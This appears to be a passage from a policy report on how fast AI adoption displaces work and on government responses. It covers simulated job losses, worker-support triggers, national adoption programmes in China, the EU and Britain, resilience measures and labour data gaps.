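Esposito and Zhang simulated sudden and gradual improvements in AI in a model of a whole economy. When AI improves, firms need fewer hours of work to make the products they already sell. Hours recover as those products get cheaper and sell more, and as entrepreneurs develop new ones. Both processes take years, so hours stay low for a long time after a sudden improvement, but recover almost as fast as they fall during a gradual one.

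The simulated improvement makes AI computing permanently 50% more efficient and cuts the basic effort of starting a new project by a quarter. On the gradual path, the efficiency gain follows an S-curve that is 95% complete after about seven years. Wages adjust freely, but existing products expand slowly, closing half the gap to a new sales level in about three and a half years.

| | Sudden gain | Gain spread over seven years |
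|---|---|---|
| Deepest fall in paid hours | 4.58%, immediately | 0.23%, after 3.8 years |
| Fall in real wages | 9.23% at first | 0.10% |
| Hours recover after | 3.0 years | 6.8 years |
| Paid hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

Hours end up at the same level on both paths. In an economy with 100 million full-time workers, the sudden fall would equal the work of 4.6 million people, 20 times the gradual fall of 230,000. The ratio of total losses is smaller because the gradual dip lasts longer. If hours fall and recover in straight lines, total lost work is about 6.9 million person-years on the sudden path, about nine times the 0.8 million on the gradual path.

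A lot of work can also move between jobs even when total hours change little. In a version of the model where existing products expand immediately, after 15 years AI has removed 2.16% of paid hours from existing products and added 2.42% through new ones. The work of more than two million people in the example economy has moved elsewhere.

The 4.58% cut in hours depends heavily on the assumption that existing products expand slowly. If they expand immediately, a sudden gain cuts hours by only 0.07%. Esposito and Zhang chose the speed of expansion for the simulation rather than estimating it from data. The long-run result depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they take much more leisure, paid hours are still 0.52% below their starting level after 15 years on the sudden path.

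The model also has no unemployment, because a single representative household supplies all the labour and wages fall until firms hire all of it. Real employers often avoid cutting pay, so a sudden gain would probably eliminate more jobs than the fall in hours suggests.

Official payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden fall of this size, so Esposito and Zhang reject the sudden path for AI so far, but they can't confirm the gradual one. Across 72 American industries, those one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 percentage points more employment at existing workplaces after late 2022, with a standard error of 1.9. The true difference could easily be zero or several points. Esposito and Zhang warn that slow diffusion and no effect would look the same in payroll data at this stage. A government therefore shouldn't treat steady employment as proof that workers are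 safe, and a future jump in capability could bring faster change than the last three years.

### Support for workers on each path

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a defined threshold. OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that governments can manage the disruption its products cause, and it gives no evidence that the proposal would work. Still, automatic support would avoid months of argument in a legislature while people are out of work.

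Setting the threshold for support is the difficult part. For example, support could begin when paid hours fall 1% below their trend. Esposito and Zhang's simulations show when that would happen.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | Deepest fall in paid hours | Does support begin? |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.5–4.6% | Yes, immediately |
| Over two years, with slow expansion of existing products | 1.1–1.9% | Yes |
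| Over five years | Less than 1% | No |
| Over seven years | 0.6% at most | No |

On the slower paths, support would never begin, no matter how many people had to change occupation. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% wouldn't fix this, because an ordinary slowdown can reduce hours by more than that.

A threshold for particular occupations or age groups would detect a gradual change sooner. Esposito and Zhang cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations. By August 2026, the data company Revelio Labs put this gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. A 10% threshold would already have triggered support if it applied to the youngest workers, but not if it applied to all ages. A hiring slump in software unrelated to AI could also widen the gap.

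Changes in one occupation could trigger support for people in other occupations too. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that aid for industry-specific displacement would repeat the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for people who had lost work to foreign trade. AI makes such rules especially hard to apply. A copywriter who loses clients, for example, often can't prove whether it happened because the clients now use a chatbot, because a competitor does, or because business is slow. Paying anyone who loses work while the threshold is exceeded would be simpler, but it would cost more.

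Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a job with lower pay. Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 finds a new job at $45,000, and the scheme covers half the loss for two years. The worker receives $7,500 a year on top of the new salary. Wage insurance suits the sudden path, on which real wages fall by 9% at first, because it encourages people to accept available work while better jobs return. It doesn't help people who can't find a job, so it has to be combined with cash support.

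Retraining works better on the gradual path than on the sudden one. If a government needs a year to set up a programme and the course takes two, the first graduates look for work three years after the shock, when hours worked in the sudden simulation have already recovered. On the gradual path, people can begin training before their old occupation shrinks much. The main risk is that they choose the wrong occupation, since AI may also be able to do the new job by the time they finish. Shorter courses with frequently updated content reduce that risk.

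Training people to use AI in their current jobs is a different policy from retraining displaced workers, although governments often call both "skills". Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, including at least two million in small and medium-sized firms. Its free courses take between 20 minutes and a day, according to Enterprise Nation, a support network for small businesses. Courses this short may help an accountant draft letters, but they won't prepare a displaced accountant for a new profession such as nursing.

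### Why a government might want faster adoption

Slow adoption spares workers a shock but also delays the benefits. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that it can also make a country lose its place among the great powers. In the ChinaTalk interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power over decades by affecting productivity across the economy. The country that invents such a technology gains little unless its ordinary firms learn to use it.

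In all of Ding's cases, the outcome depended on the supply of people who could apply a technology. Britain industrialised ahead of France and the Netherlands because it had many mechanics and machinists with good average technical knowledge, not just a few inventors like James Watt. Before the First World War, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States spread interchangeable parts through industries from sewing machines to bicycles, with help from engineers trained at universities across the country. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists, but its planned economy spread their ideas poorly. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity, then stalled in the 1990s, when it had too few software engineers to computerise the rest of its economy.

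Ding would therefore train many more average AI engineers, for example through community colleges, and give small firms and ordinary universities better access to computing. Ding also mentions vouchers that help small companies learn from leading ones.

The argument is persuasive about where to look for national advantage, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate how much any policy would add. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation. AI may need fewer specialists than computing did, because it is easier to use, but people who understand both the technology and an industry will probably still be scarce when organisations redesign their work.

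### Programmes in China, the EU and Britain

China has the most ambitious targets. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) called for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The European Union is spending on particular sectors, including hospitals and robotics, under the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025). The UK government announced its package in June 2026 in *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

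| | China: AI Plus | EU: Apply AI Strategy | UK package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | More use of AI, especially among smaller firms and in strategic industries | Fastest adoption in the G7 |
| Money | – | About €1 billion from existing EU programmes | More than £200 million |
| Main instruments | More data, computing power and trained staff; open-source AI | Sector projects, over 250 local advice centres, training, help with the AI Act | £100 million to match British firms with British AI, trials supervised with regulators, training |

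It would be hard to tell whether China had met its target, because the target combines devices with agents and doesn't specify the population the percentage refers to. If a new phone with built-in AI counts, people could meet much of the target by replacing their old phones, without changing how they work. Judging whether Britain had met its aim to be the fastest in the G7 would require one survey that covers all seven countries.

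The European and British programmes are also meant to help domestic AI industries. The European Commission wants its advice centres to promote European products, and much of Britain's money is for matching British firms with British suppliers. This may reduce dependence on foreign companies. But if the best product for a firm is American or Chinese, steering the firm towards a domestic one could lengthen its adoption lag.

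Governments can also speed adoption by making the law clearer. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose use in the United States grew rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Drones were also getting better and cheaper, so the rules may explain only part of this growth. An American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid similarly helped online business. The Commission found in its consultations that uncertainty about the AI Act was slowing adoption in Europe, and it has opened a help desk to answer firms' questions about the law.

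### Do these programmes shorten the lag?

There is no good evidence yet that adoption programmes speed up adoption. AI use among EU firms had already grown by nearly half in the year before the strategy, and use among British firms had doubled before the government announced its June 2026 package. A simple before-and-after comparison will therefore count growth that was already under way as an effect of the programme.

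Counts of firms helped are no better. The Scottish Government's *Supporting businesses to harness AI* reports that a £1 million programme helped more than 1,000 businesses in its first year. The cost was low, at less than £1,000 per business, but the count doesn't show whether those businesses adopted AI any sooner than they would have without help.

In surveys of workers, Bick and colleagues found that people were more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it or provided the tools, but training did not predict use. Differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers' characteristics explained 55% of the gap between American and European adoption, and adding employers' encouragement to these factors explained nearly all of it. Managers may encourage AI partly because it already works in their workplace. Even so, the finding on training is a reason to doubt that the number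 of completed courses, which Britain puts at more than 1.7 million, is a good measure of progress.

A government could test whether vouchers speed up adoption by allocating them by lottery. If 2,000 firms apply for 1,000 vouchers, officials can record when each firm, with or without a voucher, begins to use AI for a specified task every working day. If the median lag is 14 months with a voucher and 20 without, the programme has shortened it by six months for firms like these. Firms that apply are presumably keener than average, so the effect on others could be smaller or larger.

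A successful programme would also change the government's forecast. If the programme made adoption a fifth faster than in the earlier projection, half of American firms would be using AI by August 2028 instead of December 2028. A rule timed for that level of use would then have to start four months earlier.

The benefits of faster adoption are plausible but uncertain. Bick and colleagues found that European industries where adoption was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth in periods ending in 2024. They stress that the productivity link may not be causal. They found no clear link between adoption and employment.

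The strongest objection is that these programmes may spread unsafe uses as quickly as good ones. Suppose a diagnostic tool has a fault that takes a year to discover. If five hospitals a month adopt the tool, 60 will be using it by then. A subsidy that raises the pace to 20 a month would increase that number to 240. An official who must meet an adoption target also has little reason to slow down and check for faults.

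Faster detection can offset faster adoption. If the programme also pays for monitoring that finds the fault within three months, only 60 hospitals will be using the tool by then, the same number as on the slow path. The European strategy includes similar measures for medicine, with screening centres that test AI on local patients and guidelines for monitoring it after hospitals start using it. It is sensible to require anyone who receives a subsidy in a high-stakes field to measure and report errors.

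### Preparing institutions for many outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model from which to calculate one. Experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore think governments should prefer policies that help across many possible futures and don't restrict people on the basis of disputed predictions.

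This criticism of probabilities applies less to adoption forecasts, which can be based on past technologies and checked against surveys. But adoption forecasts don't cover how much harm a misuse of AI would do, so the case for robust policies remains.

They divide the measures into four groups:

- **General strength of society**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Knowledge and skills**, such as technical experts in government, research on risks and openness from AI developers.
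- **Direct defences**, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.
- **Wide access and competition**, including the release of open models and more than one regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, useful whatever happens with AI. They acknowledge that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend expanding access cautiously while being ready to change course.

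The best case for resilience comes from computer security. According to a 2026 Knight Institute essay, automatic software-testing programs called fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is requesting part of a dangerous virus. The check works whether the customer got the information from AI or from a textbook.

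The main reply is that some harms will arrive before institutions have adapted. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom the essay answers, argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, which justifies restricting what companies may release. Amodei argued in June 2026, according to Public TV, that AI moves much faster than the policy process and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

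The legal and security review in the earlier hospital example took nine months, almost as long as the longest likely adaptation buffer, and attackers face no such review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested", so it would be unwise to assume they will work in time.

How soon a measure can work depends largely on how many organisations have to act. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than hospitals, so screening DNA orders can protect people everywhere without waiting for each hospital to prepare. Similarly, a software company can send a fix to millions of computers automatically. But protecting old equipment at thousands of hospitals requires a separate decision at each one. A government can speed this up by reviewing defensive tools once for all of them and agreeing contracts and funding in advance.

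Narayanan and Kapoor explain why governments seldom build resilience. It requires money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive branch alone can order restrictions on a few AI companies. They find such restrictions tempting but brittle, since one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective.

### Data that would let governments respond sooner

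Much of the American data that could show whether AI is displacing workers arrives late or leaves out the affected people.

| Data | Latest period covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey of AI use | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Counts users but not how much they use AI |
| Census question on AI and employment | November 2025 to February 2026 | Asked only twice since 2023 |
| Job gains and losses by industry | First quarter of 2026, published 28 October | About seven months late |
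| Businesses without employees | 2024, published 29 September 2026 | 21 months late |

The employment question is the most direct. Tabarrok reports that in the latest round, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. Asking the question every quarter would reveal changes in those shares much sooner. The question should also cover planned hiring, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates may not think it has cut jobs. Among AI-using firms that said AI had taken over some of their employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, so changes in tasks may give an earlier warning than changes in jobs.

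Statistics also record new work later than lost work. Someone who leaves a job to start a business disappears from payroll data immediately and may not hire anyone for years. In 2024, the number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payroll jobs rose by a net 0.89 million. Most of those businesses are part-time, and Esposito and Zhang don't attribute the increase to AI. In their gradual simulation, recording new work one to three years late would make a true dip of 0.23% look like 0.6 to 1.0%. The recovery would also show up in payroll data as much as five years late, so a support scheme that relied on those data could run for years too long.

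Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that AI has displaced since a given year. If AI displaces 100 million hours and new activities provide 90 million, the ratio is 0.9. If a third of the new hours have not yet reached the statistics, the measured ratio is only 0.6. The displaced hours are even harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how much work people would have done without AI. A rough historical version of the ratio is 1.09 or 2.92, depending on how one counts the losses, so the ratio isn't ready to be used to trigger support.

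For now, a government would gain more from ordinary data published faster:

- Employment and vacancies by detailed occupation and age, every month.
- Hours of AI use and the number of tasks handed to agents, in the same words each time.
- Survey answers linked to payroll records, as researchers have done in Denmark, with protection for privacy.
- Reports of failures and misuse from the organisations involved. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database relies on news stories, which cover only the incidents that journalists find interesting.

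Britain has persuaded more than 30 companies, including BT and Rolls-Royce, to share data on how they use AI at work. The data could show how use deepens inside firms, which national surveys measure badly. But the companies volunteered, most are large, and some, such as Microsoft, sell AI, so their data would be a poor basis for estimating AI use at a typical small firm.

### Policies for four cases

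A forecaster can combine the expected adoption lag with the number of users needed to cause a harm. If a few users can cause it, attackers can act soon after release, so a long lag mainly means that defenders will be slow to adopt the capability.

| Case | Example | Policies that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Short lag, few users needed | A cheap agent spreads to most firms within a year and also helps novices break into networks | Tests before release, early access for defenders, automatic software repairs, emergency instructions written in advance |
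| Long lag, few users needed | Attackers use a new model at once, while hospitals need years to install AI defences | Shared security reviews and funding before the ability appears, screening by DNA suppliers, backup systems that work without the network |
| Short lag, many users needed | Firms automate much of their office work within two years | Cash support that starts automatically, wage insurance, monthly data by occupation, adoption subsidies only with monitoring |
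| Long lag, many users needed | Firms reorganise gradually over 10 or 20 years | Retraining, randomised trials of adoption programmes, clearer law, rules that start at a measured level of use |
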